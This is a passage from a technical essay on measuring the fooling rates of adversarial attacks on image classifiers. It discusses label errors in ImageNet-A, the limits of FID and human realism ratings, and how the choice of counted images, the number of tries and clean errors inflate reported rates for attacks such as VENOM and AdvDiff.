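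The researchers downloaded photographs from iNaturalist, where people post and identify wildlife pictures, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. They used the users' tags as provisional labels. Two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either version predicted its labeled class for any crop or gave that class more than 15% confidence. They also allowed each confusion, such as lynx for Persian cat, at most 15 times on the shortlist. Finally, graduate students who had memorized the classes picked clear photographs that showed only one of them.

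The researchers started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The ResNet-50 filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and the students chose 80.

The two filtering networks have a fooling rate of 100% on ImageNet-A, however accurate they are, because the researchers kept only photographs that both networks misclassified. The filter passed 11% of the downloaded dragonfly photographs. That isn't an ordinary error rate either, because the networks had to misclassify a photograph in all ten crops, and some of the users' tags were presumably wrong.

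The rates for other classifiers are more informative. A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch classified 2.17% of ImageNet-A correctly. DenseNet-121, a different kind of network that was not used in the filtering, got about 2% right. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes, so the ImageNet-A photographs exposed weaknesses that many networks of the time shared.

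The 2% accuracy is now out of date. In the same paper, a larger network with a newer design reached 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, reached 28.2%. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists 50.1% for a mid-sized version of CLIP without extra training on ImageNet. Ordinary training on ImageNet then raised its ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3% but lowered its ImageNet-A accuracy to 36.6%. The fooling rate on these 7,500 photographs can therefore be anywhere from 50% to 100%, depending on the classifier. CLIP dates from 2021, so the best current accuracy may be higher than 50.1%.

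If S contained only unmodified photographs, it would exclude part of ImageNet itself. Fazlija and colleagues needed unedited photographs for their own study, so they took the images in ImageNet's validation set that were easiest for their classifier and inspected them by hand. They could use the top three images as they were in only 447 of the 1,000 classes. In the other classes, they found watermarks, filters, colored borders, collages and computer-rendered objects. They dropped the class "website" because its images are screenshots.

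### How selection collects wrong labels

A real photograph can have the wrong label, and a filter that keeps a classifier's failures also keeps labeling mistakes. If a Flickr user tags a cauliflower as "broccoli" and the classifier predicts "cauliflower", the filter counts the correct prediction as an error and keeps the photograph.

Suppose that a classifier is wrong about 5% of photographs, that 3% of the labels are wrong, and that the two kinds of mistake are independent. Among 10,000 photographs, we would expect:

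| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 9,215 | 285 |
| Classifier wrong | 485 | 15 |

The filter keeps 485 photographs that the classifier got wrong and 285 that it got right but whose labels are wrong, so about 37% of these 770 apparent errors are spurious. It also keeps most of the last 15, dropping only those where the classifier and the label name the same wrong class. Counting all 15 as real errors lowers the spurious share only to 36%.

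If e is the classifier's error rate and w the share of wrong labels, then, leaving out the images where both are wrong,

spurious share = w(1 − e) / (w(1 − e) + e(1 − w))

If 3% of photographs have wrong labels and we keep only those where a classifier disagrees with the label, wrongly labeled photographs make up 11% of the kept set for a classifier that errs on 20% of photographs and 75% for one that errs on 1%. A better classifier leaves fewer photographs, and a larger share of them have wrong labels.

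Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, using the corrected ImageNet labels by Volkov and colleagues. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the quarter of the images that one ResNet-50 misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified. Someone building a hard test wants images that have a correct label and a single labeled object, and in which none of the classifiers names anything that is really there. Only 11% of the 1,892 images met these conditions, leaving out a few with uncertain labels.

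The simple calculation assumes that the network's errors are independent of the labeling errors. This is a reasonable starting point, but it overstates the share of wrong labels for the single ResNet-50. If every mislabeled image had survived its filter, nearly 40% of the survivors would have had wrong labels instead of 28%. The network must therefore have agreed with the wrong label on more than a third of the mislabeled images, presumably because its training labels contain similar mistakes.

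The problem also occurs without deliberate filtering. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports an expert review of the mistakes that top classifiers still made on ImageNet. According to Guo, roughly half were not actually mistakes.

#### Wrong labels in ImageNet-A

ImageNet-A itself seems to have avoided most of this problem. Guo had one annotator label a sample without seeing the dataset's labels, and estimated that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 16%. That is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied ImageNet-A's automatic filter to ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 classes, 24% of the remaining photographs had wrong labels. The students' hand selection probably removed many such cases from ImageNet-A, but we can't be sure because the two sets of photographs are different.

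Volkov and colleagues put the number of mislabeled photographs in ImageNet-A at 433 or more, which is 5.8%. They used two models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, which gave the same answer for 3,541 of the 7,500 photographs. That shared answer differed from the ImageNet-A label 14.80% of the time. On ImageNet photographs of the same classes, the models' shared answers were wrong only 2.57% of the time, so the researchers attributed the difference to bad labels:

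(14.80% − 2.57%) × 3,541 ≈ 433

The estimate of 433 mislabeled photographs is described as a lower bound because it counts none among the 3,959 on which the models disagree. But it assumes that when two models agree, they are right as often on ImageNet-A as on ImageNet. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that fool classifiers, so the models may well share more mistakes there, and the true number could be below 433.

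Wrong labels matter more as classifiers improve. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score about 90%, roughly the accuracy Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for their graduate students. At that error rate, wrong labels could explain at most 10 of DenseNet-121's 98 failures per 100 photographs, but as many as 10 of the 15 failures of a better model.

#### Photographs with no correct class

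Hendrycks and colleagues also built ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a T. rex, which has no class of its own, although the similar-looking triceratops does. They took candidates from a larger version of ImageNet, kept those that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence, and chose clear ones by hand.

The ImageNet-O photographs are meant to contain nothing from the 1,000 classes a classifier can choose from, so every answer would count as wrong and any classifier's fooling rate would be 100%. The researchers instead test whether a classifier is less confident about these photographs than about ordinary ImageNet ones. The score is 100% if confidence separates the two groups perfectly and about 17% if it does no better than chance. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. Guo cites an inspection that found an object from the 1,000 classes in 20%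 of the ImageNet-O images, so here too some labels may be wrong, and some of the confident answers may be right.

Researchers have also used this approach with vision-language models. Guo lists NaturalBench (2024) among the tests built by screening for models' failures. Its makers discarded about 40% of their candidate image pairs because one caption could describe both images.

### Images that a generator is likely to produce

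For generated images, nobody can appeal to a camera. Song and colleagues instead look for images that are likely under their GAN. Each number in the random vector z normally comes from a bell curve centered on 0, and the attack's penalty for straying from the starting vector, z⁰, is

(1/m) Σ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0)

Here m is the number of entries in the vector. Each entry can move by up to ε without penalty, and the penalty grows with any further movement. This should keep the search among vectors the generator might have received anyway. Song and colleagues say they added the penalty for variety, since without it the search might find the same image for a class every time. Choosing the most likely vector would have a similar drawback, because that is always the vector of zeros.

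A computer can apply this test to a single image, but the test measures whether the vector is typical, not whether the picture is. A GAN gives no probability for the picture itself, and a poor generator can turn a typical vector into an unrecognizable smudge. The test can also exclude natural images. If the generator has learned only neat pictures of whole broccoli heads, it will never produce a half-eaten floret under a kitchen lamp, though anyone could photograph one.

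Song and colleagues depart from their own standard in a second version of the attack, which adds adjustable noise to the finished image. For handwritten digits, the noise can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the generator would no longer produce the result. People still confirmed the intended digit about as often with the noise (85.0% of images) as without it (85.2%).

### Asking people which image is synthetic

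Song and colleagues also tested directly whether their digits look realistic. For comparison, they used a standard attack that changes the pixels of a real digit. They raised the limit on those changes to 0.31 for one classifier and 0.2 for the other, so that the standard attack fooled each about as often as their own attack seemed to. They then showed annotators pairs of one adversarial image and one unmodified digit from the dataset, and asked which was synthetic. An annotator who guessed would be right half the time.

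| Classifier under attack | Correct on large pixel changes | Correct on generated digits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 92.9% | 76.8% |
| Second | 87.6% | 78.2% |

The generated digits look more natural than the heavily altered ones, as Song and colleagues conclude, but annotators can still often tell them from real digits. If annotators spot some of the images and guess on the rest, the share they spot is twice the percentage they get right, minus 100%. For the first classifier, they would spot about 54% of the generated digits and 86% of the altered ones.

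Song and colleagues define S as the set of images that look realistic to people, but their published fooling rate of 86.6% for the first classifier requires only that people see the intended digit. As a rough guide, suppose that each image looks fake either to everyone or to nobody. Then 46% of the digits look real and 86.6% show the intended class, so between 33% and 46% do both. Applying their definition of S could therefore have cut the published rate by about half or more.

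### What FID measures

Many researchers avoid questions to people by reporting the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two batches of images. A network called Inception first turns each image into a long list of numbers that describe its visual features. For each batch, a computer then finds the average list, μ, and a table Σ that records how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. The distance is

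FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where "tr" means the sum of the entries on the diagonal. A lower FID means that the batches are more alike. If each image had only one feature, with average μ and standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to

(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

This simpler version is enough to show why FID can't certify a single image. Suppose the feature has average 0 and standard deviation 1 in real photographs, and compare three batches of 1,000 images with them:

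| Batch | Average | Standard deviation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of one ordinary image, with value 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 999 typical images and one freak, with value 10 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.002 |
| 500 images with value −1 and 500 with value 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The freak image barely affects the FID, while a batch of only ordinary images scores about 400 times worse because it lacks variety. The last batch scores a perfect 0 even though its values are distributed quite differently from those of real photographs. A good FID is evidence that a batch has roughly the right average and amount of variation, but any particular image in it could look unnatural.

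A high FID doesn't prove that images are unnatural either. Hendrycks and colleagues found an FID of 0.99 between ImageNet's validation and test sets, and 50.40 between ImageNet-A and the validation set, even though ImageNet-A consists of real photographs. Those photographs are unusual compared with ImageNet's, and they may also show a different mix of subjects. FID measures how closely a set of images resembles a particular collection, so it measures naturalness only if that collection is a good standard for it.

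### Rating images against real photographs

Fazlija and colleagues also use the source collection as the standard, but they ask people to make the comparison. Their formal definition allows a difference of 0.2 between the average ratings of altered and original images. They tested six attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photographs, each showing a single ImageNet object and no obvious editing. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained on slightly altered images to make it harder to fool.

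Three of the attacks change colors. SemAdv shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph, cAdv recolors selected regions, and Natural Color Fool (NCF) gives regions colors that the same kinds of things typically have in other photographs. The other three use diffusion models. DiffAttack changes the model's compressed version of a photograph, AdvPP searches for misclassified images close to the original, and ACA redraws the photograph almost entirely.

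Fazlija and colleagues invited 599 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants, and collected complete ratings from 346 of them. Participants first had to pass a test for color blindness and identify the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. The main study also included six checks of their attention. Each person saw 50 real photographs and 50 successful adversarial images from one attack, one at a time and in random order, and rated each on a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). These were the averages, with gaps calculated before rounding:

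| Attack | Fooling rate | Altered images | Real photographs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

#### The equivalence test

If an ordinary significance test finds no difference between two averages, the images may be equally convincing, or there may have been too few raters to detect a difference. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, where the starting assumption is that the averages differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in both directions.

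All six attacks failed the test. It easily ruled out that people found the altered images more real than the photographs by over 0.2 points, but gave no evidence against people finding the photographs more real by that margin. A seventh attack, designed to work on unseen classifiers, also failed. Its images averaged −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs, and it fooled the victim classifier on only 108 of the 2,966 photographs.

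The margin of 0.2 is open to question. Fazlija and colleagues drew millions of random groups of 50 people from their first three experiments and measured how far each group's average rating for real photographs was from the overall average. The largest deviation was about 0.2. The margin therefore reflects how much ratings vary between groups of people, and is little guide to how large a difference would matter in practice. But the choice doesn't affect the result, since all six attacks would have failed the test even with a margin of 1.

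If the 0.2 condition applies to an attack's output as a whole, none of the six attacks produced a valid adversarial example, and NCF's fooling rate drops from 92.2% to zero. Judging each image separately would be fairer to attacks with a few good results, but the study collected too few ratings to do so. The 61 participants in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings to 1,839 altered images, fewer than two per image. AdvPP's images got about ten each, because there were only 241 of them.

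#### What the ratings can't tell us

Real photographs didn't get close to +2 either. Their average over all six experiments was 0.87, with a standard deviation of 1.3, so people must have given many of them a 0 or less. The photographs also got lower ratings in the AdvPP and ACA experiments, even though they came from the same collection. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that more convincing altered images made people less sure about the real ones. This shift in ratings is a good reason to compare averages within an experiment rather than set a fixed score above which an image counts as natural.

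The participants were also looking for edits. The study's public title was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and people who did well could join a leaderboard. The instructions listed unusual coloring and overly sharp edges as signs of modification. The study shows that alert, motivated people can detect the edits, but someone scrolling through photographs would presumably notice less, so an image that the participants detected might still pass as natural in everyday use.

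Participants also didn't have to say what an image showed, so a convincing picture of the wrong object could have scored well. This is a particular worry with ACA, whose images only vaguely resemble the originals, according to Fazlija and colleagues. About 53% of the ACA images that people rated also fooled all four of the other classifiers the researchers tried, compared with 17% for DiffAttack and about 5% or less for the remaining attacks. Class drift could explain ACA's higher rate, as it could for SD-NAE, but ACA might also just be a stronger attack.

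### Can software replace the raters?

A full study of one attack costs about $293, so Fazlija and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rate the images on the same scale. Rating 2,966 images this way costs less than $5. GPT-4o rated 96% of the real photographs positively and 89–95% of the images from four of the attacks negatively. It rated only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's negatively.

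GPT-4o gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, a whole point higher than people did. It gave the real photographs an average of 1.81, so the gap was 1.31, far above the margin of 0.2. Comparing each attack's average with that of the real photographs would have rejected all six attacks, just as people did, but a researcher who looked only at the +0.50 might think that AdvPP had passed. GPT-4o is much less reliable for individual images, since it failed to flag 71% of AdvPP's. Newer models may do better, but their makers would have to test them on convincing images like these, because garish ones are easy to flag.

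Image-quality measures did worse. Fazlija and colleagues calculated a version of FID that uses features from DINOv2, a newer network than Inception. By this measure, NCF was the best attack, with a distance of 147, and AdvPP was the worst, with 1,865, but people ranked AdvPP above NCF. When the researchers combined eight measures into one ranking, NCF again came first, while AdvPP and ACA came last.

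The number of images may partly explain the reversal. NCF had about 2,700 successes and AdvPP only 241, and distances of this kind tend to be higher for small batches. Ranking the six attacks by distance gives nearly the same order as ranking them by number of successes, with only cAdv out of place. If batch size did affect the distances, attacks scored better for succeeding often, regardless of how their images looked. Comparing equal numbers of images made from the same photographs would show how much of the reversal remains.

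Measures that compare each altered image with its original avoid this problem, but they didn't match people's ratings well either. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 of them. The most consistent, TOPIQ, had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, and slightly below 0 for cAdv, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

### Can an edited-looking image be a fair test?

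Suppose an attacker tints a photograph of broccoli purple. The tint is obvious, but anyone can still see that the photograph shows broccoli. If the classifier answers "cauliflower", it has made a mistake, and it seems odd to excuse the mistake because the picture looks edited. Goodfellow's view that the limit on pixel changes exists to keep the label known, not to hide the attack, supports counting this image as an adversarial example.

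Standard accuracy scores already count images that are clearly not ordinary photographs of the real thing. Volkov and colleagues found 410 single-class ImageNet validation images in which the object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, scored 79.0% on these and 88.8% on single-class images overall.

The main objection to changing an image's colors is class drift, where the edit changes what people think the object is. Color is part of how people recognize many things, so if an attacker bleaches broccoli white, some people will see a cauliflower. Asking people what they see addresses this objection, but asking them to rate how edited the picture looks doesn't, because a skillful edit could turn broccoli into a flawless cauliflower.

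Appearance matters when the claim is about ordinary photographs or about escaping notice. NCF's 92.2% fooling rate is good evidence that strange colors confuse this ResNet-50, but poor evidence about how it handles phone photos. An attacker who needs to get past a human moderator would also have little use for an image with a bright red tint.

Evaluations should therefore record the class and the appearance separately. Suppose an attack edits 1,000 photographs and 500 of the results fool the classifier. People still see the original object in 450 of those, and 90 of the 450 also look unedited. The strict fooling rate is 45%, or 9% if the images must also look unedited. A developer whose users apply filters to their pictures should worry about the 45% rate, while the moderator's employer would want the 9% rate.

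## Which images enter the count

The same attack on the same classifier and images can have different reported fooling rates, depending on which images are counted. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 images right, and an attack then makes it miss 400 of those 800. One team divides 400 by 800 and reports a fooling rate of 50%. Another divides 400 by all 1,000 images and reports 40%. A third also counts the 200 images the classifier got wrong before the attack, and reports 600 out of 1,000, or 60%.

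### Images that the classifier already gets wrong

Several recent papers use the 50% version. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that combine sound, pictures and text, leaves out inputs that the model already gets wrong so that ordinary errors don't inflate the rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), about attacks on classifiers of radar images, gives the formula

fooling rate = images right before the attack and wrong after it / images right before the attack

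It cites Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for the term "fooling rate", although they count any changed answer, even a correction.

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports this rate alongside the accuracy under attack, which is the share of all images that the classifier still gets right. The two are linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − fooling rate)

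In the example, this is 80% × 50% = 40%. Both numbers are useful because they can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose classifier A gets 95% of images right and an attack fools it on half of those, while classifier B gets 60% right and the attack fools it on 30% of those. A has the higher fooling rate, 50% against 30%, but it gets 47.5% of all images right under attack, compared with 42% for B. B's fooling rate may be lower partly because B had already failed on the difficult images, which are often the easiest to attack.

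*How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) points out that the set of correctly classified images can differ between models even when the starting images are the same. A fairer comparison of two classifiers would use only the images that both classify correctly.

There is one good reason to count images that the classifier already got wrong, and it applies only to classifiers that can decline to answer when they are unsure. Suppose such a classifier ranks "cauliflower" first for a picture of broccoli but isn't confident enough to answer, and an attack raises its confidence until it does. The attack has done harm, because the classifier now gives a wrong answer where it would have given none. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) counts such cases in its error rate, and notes that related work on detecting attacks leaves them out.

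For an image made from scratch, the "image before the attack" is the one the generator makes from the same prompt and random numbers with the attack switched off. Researchers can check it as they would a photograph.

### Which classes and photographs stay in

Lin and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 100 random ImageNet classes. They kept the 25 classes for which the classifier predicted the requested class at least 90% of the time. From these they picked by hand the ten whose meaning they found clearest.

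The 90% rule removed three-quarters of the classes. Many may have failed because of the generator, a small version of Stable Diffusion that made images only 128 pixels wide, and others because of the classifier. The rule compares f(x) with y, so it can't separate the two causes. It usefully removes ambiguous names like "crane", but it also removes classes that the classifier is bad at.

Counting only the 25 easy classes probably lowered the reported rate of 43.5%. For example, if an attack succeeded on 40% of attempts in those classes and 70% in the other 75, the average over all 100 would be 62.5%. But people would find many of the images in the other classes harder to judge.

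Fazlija and colleagues filtered photographs instead:

| Step | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's validation set | 50,000 |
| Keep those with exactly one ImageNet object, according to corrected labels | 39,394 |
| Keep up to five per class that the victim classifier gets right with the most confidence | 4,951 |
| Inspect by hand, crop, replace or remove | 2,966 |

The original images were chosen to be easy for the victim classifier, so that no attack would get adversarial examples "for free". The set covers nearly all of ImageNet's classes, while Lin and colleagues' set covers ten. But because it contains the easiest photographs in each class, an attack presumably has to change them more to cause a misclassification. The AdvPP attack's 8.1% fooling rate might therefore be higher on typical photographs. For the same reason, NCF's 92.2% fooling rate is more impressive, regardless of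 how people judged its colors.

Averaging over classes can also change the fooling rate. *SAIPAS* computes a rate for each class and then takes the mean. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 10 of 100 images in one class and 8 of 10 in another. The mean of the two rates is 45%, but the attack fooled the classifier on only 18 of 110 images, or 16%.

### How many tries make one attempt

If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

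1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 14% | 46% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |

Lin and colleagues allow 20 steps per run, and the successful runs found their first good adversarial image after 9.66 steps on average. If the first successes were spread evenly over the 20 steps, a limit of ten steps would have cut the fooling rate to about 22%. (The steps aren't independent, since each builds on the one before, so the table is only a rough guide here.)

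Twenty tries can produce misclassified images without any attack. The classes that Lin and colleagues kept had a clean error of up to 10%. For a class at that limit, a set of 20 new images would include at least one misclassified image 88% of the time. The proper baseline is surely much lower, because their 20 images are all variants of one that the classifier got right. Making 20 random changes of the same size to each starting image would show how much lower.

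Dai and colleagues also allow several tries. Their AdvDiff attack runs the whole denoising process five times for each ImageNet image and ten times for each handwritten digit, adjusting the starting noise after each pass. They found that more passes raise the success rate against an accurate classifier but lower image quality. If the five passes were independent, a 71% success rate on each would produce their published 99.8%. The real single-pass rate may well be higher, because they say the attack already does well without many passes.

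Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues' VENOM attack also repeats until it succeeds or reaches a set number of rounds. For an attack with unlimited restarts, like Song and colleagues', the average number of restarts per success is a much better measure of how hard the classifier is to fool.

#### When the answers vary

Some models can give different answers to the same question, so *JevAdvBench* (2026), a benchmark for a question-answering model, asks each question three times. A question enters the count only if at least two of the three answers are right before the attack, and the attack succeeds only if at least two are wrong afterwards. If each attacked answer has a 30% chance of being wrong, this rule gives a success rate of 22%, compared with 66% if one wrong answer were enough.

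The benchmark also measures how often the model goes wrong without an attack. This happened on 4 of 2,388 calls (0.17%), which is too rare to matter.

Which images enter the count matters more for defenses that clean up an image with a diffusion model before classifying it. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes an attack on such a defense, starting with 64 correctly classified images. The cleaning is partly random, so the classifier can get a photograph right once and wrong the next time, even without an attack. If this happens 5% of the time and the attacker gets 20 tries, 64% of images will fail at least once without any attack. Unattacked images should therefore go through the defense as many times as attacked ones. This takes a lot of computing time, since one high-end graphics processor could handle only 16 images a day in this experiment. With 64 images, a measured rate of 50% also has a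 sampling error of about 12 points either way.

### Dropping an invalid image or counting it as a failure

In the batch of 100 broccoli images used earlier to compare the counting rules, the classifier gave an answer other than "broccoli" for 47. People saw broccoli in 80 of the 100 images, including 30 of those 47. If the 20 invalid images, in which people did not see broccoli, count as failed attempts to fool the classifier, the fooling rate is 30/100, or 30%. If they are excluded, it is 30/80, or 37.5%.

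Both rates are reasonable measures. The 30% is the chance that one attempt gives the attacker a usable image, and the 37.5% is the classifier's error rate on images that really show broccoli. But the second can make a poor attack look effective. If 990 of 1,000 images are noise and 8 of the other 10 fool the classifier, the attack scores 80% if the noise is excluded and 0.8% if it counts as failure. If the attack keeps only images that fool the classifier, excluding the invalid ones leaves a rate of 100%, however few remain. Researchers who exclude images should therefore report how many they excluded.

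Dropping images also takes more checking, because people have to look at all 100 images, not just the 47 mismatches, to find the denominator of 80.

The count also depends on how strictly people judge validity. When Lin and colleagues tested Song and colleagues' method on BigGAN, they accepted some successes that didn't look very natural, and the success rate was still only 14.0%. Stricter judging would have lowered it further.

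### The VENOM experiment

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues compared four attacks that generate images from scratch, including their own. They prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of ImageNet classes. Before any attack, a ResNet-50 predicted the requested class for only 40% of the images. They attributed the low accuracy to ambiguous labels such as "drake" and "black widow", and discarded every label whose generated image the ResNet-50 misclassified. This left 466 of the 1,000 labels and raised accuracy to 72%. They then generated five images per label, or 2,330 for each attack.

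Under the assumed-label rule, an attack that did nothing would therefore have a fooling rate of 60% on the full list of labels and 28% on the filtered list.

The clean error stayed at 28%, probably because the filter was weak. It seems to have tested each label on a single image, so a label the classifier gets right half the time had an even chance of staying in. Lin and colleagues' filter used 100 images per class and a 90% threshold.

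ResNet-50 was also the classifier under attack. Some of the 534 discarded labels may have been clear to people but hard for this network, in which case the filter removed some of the weaknesses that an attack is supposed to find.

SD-NAE already used Stable Diffusion, but AdvDiff and another attack, AdvDiffuser, had used other generators. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues rebuilt both on Stable Diffusion to make the comparison fairer. All four attacks targeted ResNet-50, and the researchers then tried the images on three other networks:

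| Attack | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 | ViT | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-NAE | 55.15% | 57.33% | 50.86% | 61.51% |
| AdvDiff | 98.80% | 60.65% | 42.45% | 58.20% |
| AdvDiffuser | 31.38% | 41.12% | 33.05% | 45.20% |
| VENOM | 99.18% | 50.39% | 34.98% | 50.80% |

They judged nearly half of the SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser images invalid and saw strong distortions in some AdvDiff images. SD-NAE seems to transfer best overall, but they call its high rates misleading.

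The 31.38% fooling rate for AdvDiffuser may depend on how the attack was rebuilt. Dai and colleagues also rebuilt it, and their version fooled a ResNet-50 on 95.4% of images, about three times the rate here. Clean errors can't explain the low figure, since they can only raise a rate. The different generator or a weaker attack setting seems a more likely cause.

### Subtracting the clean error

We can roughly estimate how much of each ResNet-50 rate comes from the attack. Let a be the measured rate, c the clean error, and r the share of correctly classified images that the attack breaks. If every image that was wrong before the attack stays wrong, then

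a = c + (1 − c)r

and so

r = (a − c) / (1 − c)

With c = 28%, the results are:

| Attack | Measured rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 31.38% | 4.7% |
| SD-NAE | 55.15% | 37.7% |
| AdvDiff | 98.80% | 98.3% |
| VENOM | 99.18% | 98.9% |

For AdvDiffuser, the classifier would have misclassified about 652 of the 2,330 images even without the attack. The attack would have added only about 79 errors among the other 1,678.

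Several things could make this rough calculation wrong, most importantly its assumption that clean errors persist. An attack changes the image and may make it easier to classify. If only half of the clean errors persisted, they would contribute 14 points to the measured rate instead of 28. The corrected rate would be 24% for AdvDiffuser and 57% for SD-NAE.

The assumption is most plausible when the attacked image looks much like the clean one. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues measured this with LPIPS, a score of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. The average was 0.06 for VENOM, 0.08 for AdvDiff, 0.16 for AdvDiffuser and 0.56 for SD-NAE. Because SD-NAE changes its images so much, some of the errors on its clean images probably disappeared after the attack, and 37.7% may be too low.

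For VENOM, the assumption hardly matters. If the attack fooled the classifier on every image it had originally classified correctly, those images would contribute only 72 points of the 99.18%, so at least 27 points must come from images that were already misclassified. At least 97% of the clean errors therefore persisted, and the corrected rate is between 98.9% and 100%.

The clean error on these images, c, is also uncertain. AdvDiffuser's corrected rate would be 7.3% if c were 26% and 2.0% if c were 30%. The calculation also assumes that the 2,330 images include those ResNet-50 got wrong beforehand, and that any wrong class counts as a success. The measured rates would need no correction if the researchers had excluded those images, and many clean errors wouldn't have counted if they had required a particular wrong class.

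The correction removes only mismatches that existed before the attack. If SD-NAE turned a correctly classified image of broccoli into an image of cauliflower, that image still counts towards the 37.7%. The corrected figure is therefore still an assumed-label rate, and a strict rate would require people to judge the images.

The choice of which images to count makes little difference when the clean error is small. In Song and colleagues' transfer tests, one certified classifier got 98.2% of ordinary digits right and 63.0% of the adversarial ones. They report this as both a 37.0% success rate for the attack and a 35.2-point drop in accuracy. Dividing the drop by the clean accuracy gives a corrected rate of 35.8%.

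### Why bad images fool every classifier

Corrupted images inflate transfer rates much as images that have drifted to another class do. If an attack reduces an image to a smear of color, every classifier still assigns it one of 1,000 classes. That class will rarely match the requested one by chance, so the image counts as a success against nearly all of the classifiers.

If a share q of the images is corrupted in this way, and a share t of the rest fools a new classifier, then

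measured transfer rate = q + (1 − q)t

Suppose half of an attack's images are corrupted and all of these count as transfers, while 10% of the others transfer. The measured transfer rate is 55%. An attack with no corrupted images and a 30% transfer rate looks much worse, although its valid images transfer three times as often.

SD-NAE's similar rates on all four networks fit this pattern well. AdvDiffuser's rates don't. If nearly half of its images were invalid and invalid images almost always fooled the classifier, its rate on ResNet-50 should be close to 50%, not 31%. ResNet-50 must have recognized the requested class in many images that people rejected. This is quite possible, because AdvDiffuser's typical fault is to smooth away too much detail, which can make an image look wrong without hiding the object. (It is also possible that "nearly half" refers only to the images that fooled the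 classifier.)

Oddly, AdvDiffuser fooled all three other networks more often than it fooled ResNet-50, the network it attacked. A simple explanation is that the other networks make some errors even without an attack. The researchers had kept only labels that worked for ResNet-50, which gave that network an advantage.

If images that a network misclassifies before an attack stay misclassified after it, the network's clean error can't be higher than its lowest fooling rate under any attack. That limit is 41% for Inception-v3, 33% for ViT and 45% for MLP-Mixer. If the clean errors were at those limits, VENOM's corrected transfer rates would be 16%, 3% and 10%, instead of the measured 50%, 35% and 51%. If the clean errors were lower, the corrected rates could be much closer to the measured ones. Running the unattacked images through the three networks would measure the clean errors directly and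 take very little compute.

In Dai and colleagues' transfer tests, too, one network, AdvProp, probably got many of the images wrong before anyone attacked them. All six attacks that they tried fooled it on roughly 70% to 95% of generated images. One of the comparison attacks, AutoAttack, adds faint noise to an image. With noise built for ResNet-50, it fooled AdvProp on 69.6% of the images but a robustly trained Inception network on only 14.6%.

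#### The same attacks on real photographs

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also ran AdvDiff and VENOM on existing photographs. The resulting images look almost identical to the originals, and the researchers consider all of them valid.

| Classifier | AdvDiff, from scratch | AdvDiff, from photographs | VENOM, from scratch | VENOM, from photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (attacked) | 98.80% | 99.80% | 99.18% | 98.70% |
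| Inception-v3 | 60.65% | 36.52% | 50.39% | 45.80% |
| ViT | 42.45% | 12.83% | 34.98% | 17.20% |
| MLP-Mixer | 58.20% | 29.24% | 50.80% | 36.00% |

The rates on ResNet-50 barely change, but every transfer rate falls, and AdvDiff's rate on ViT falls by more than two-thirds. We would expect this if clean errors and invalid images had inflated the rates for images made from scratch, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the two experiments used different starting images. Smaller changes to the photographs don't seem to explain the lower transfer rates, at least for VENOM, whose average LPIPS was higher on photographs (0.14) than on images made from scratch (0.06).

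#### The denominator of a transfer rate

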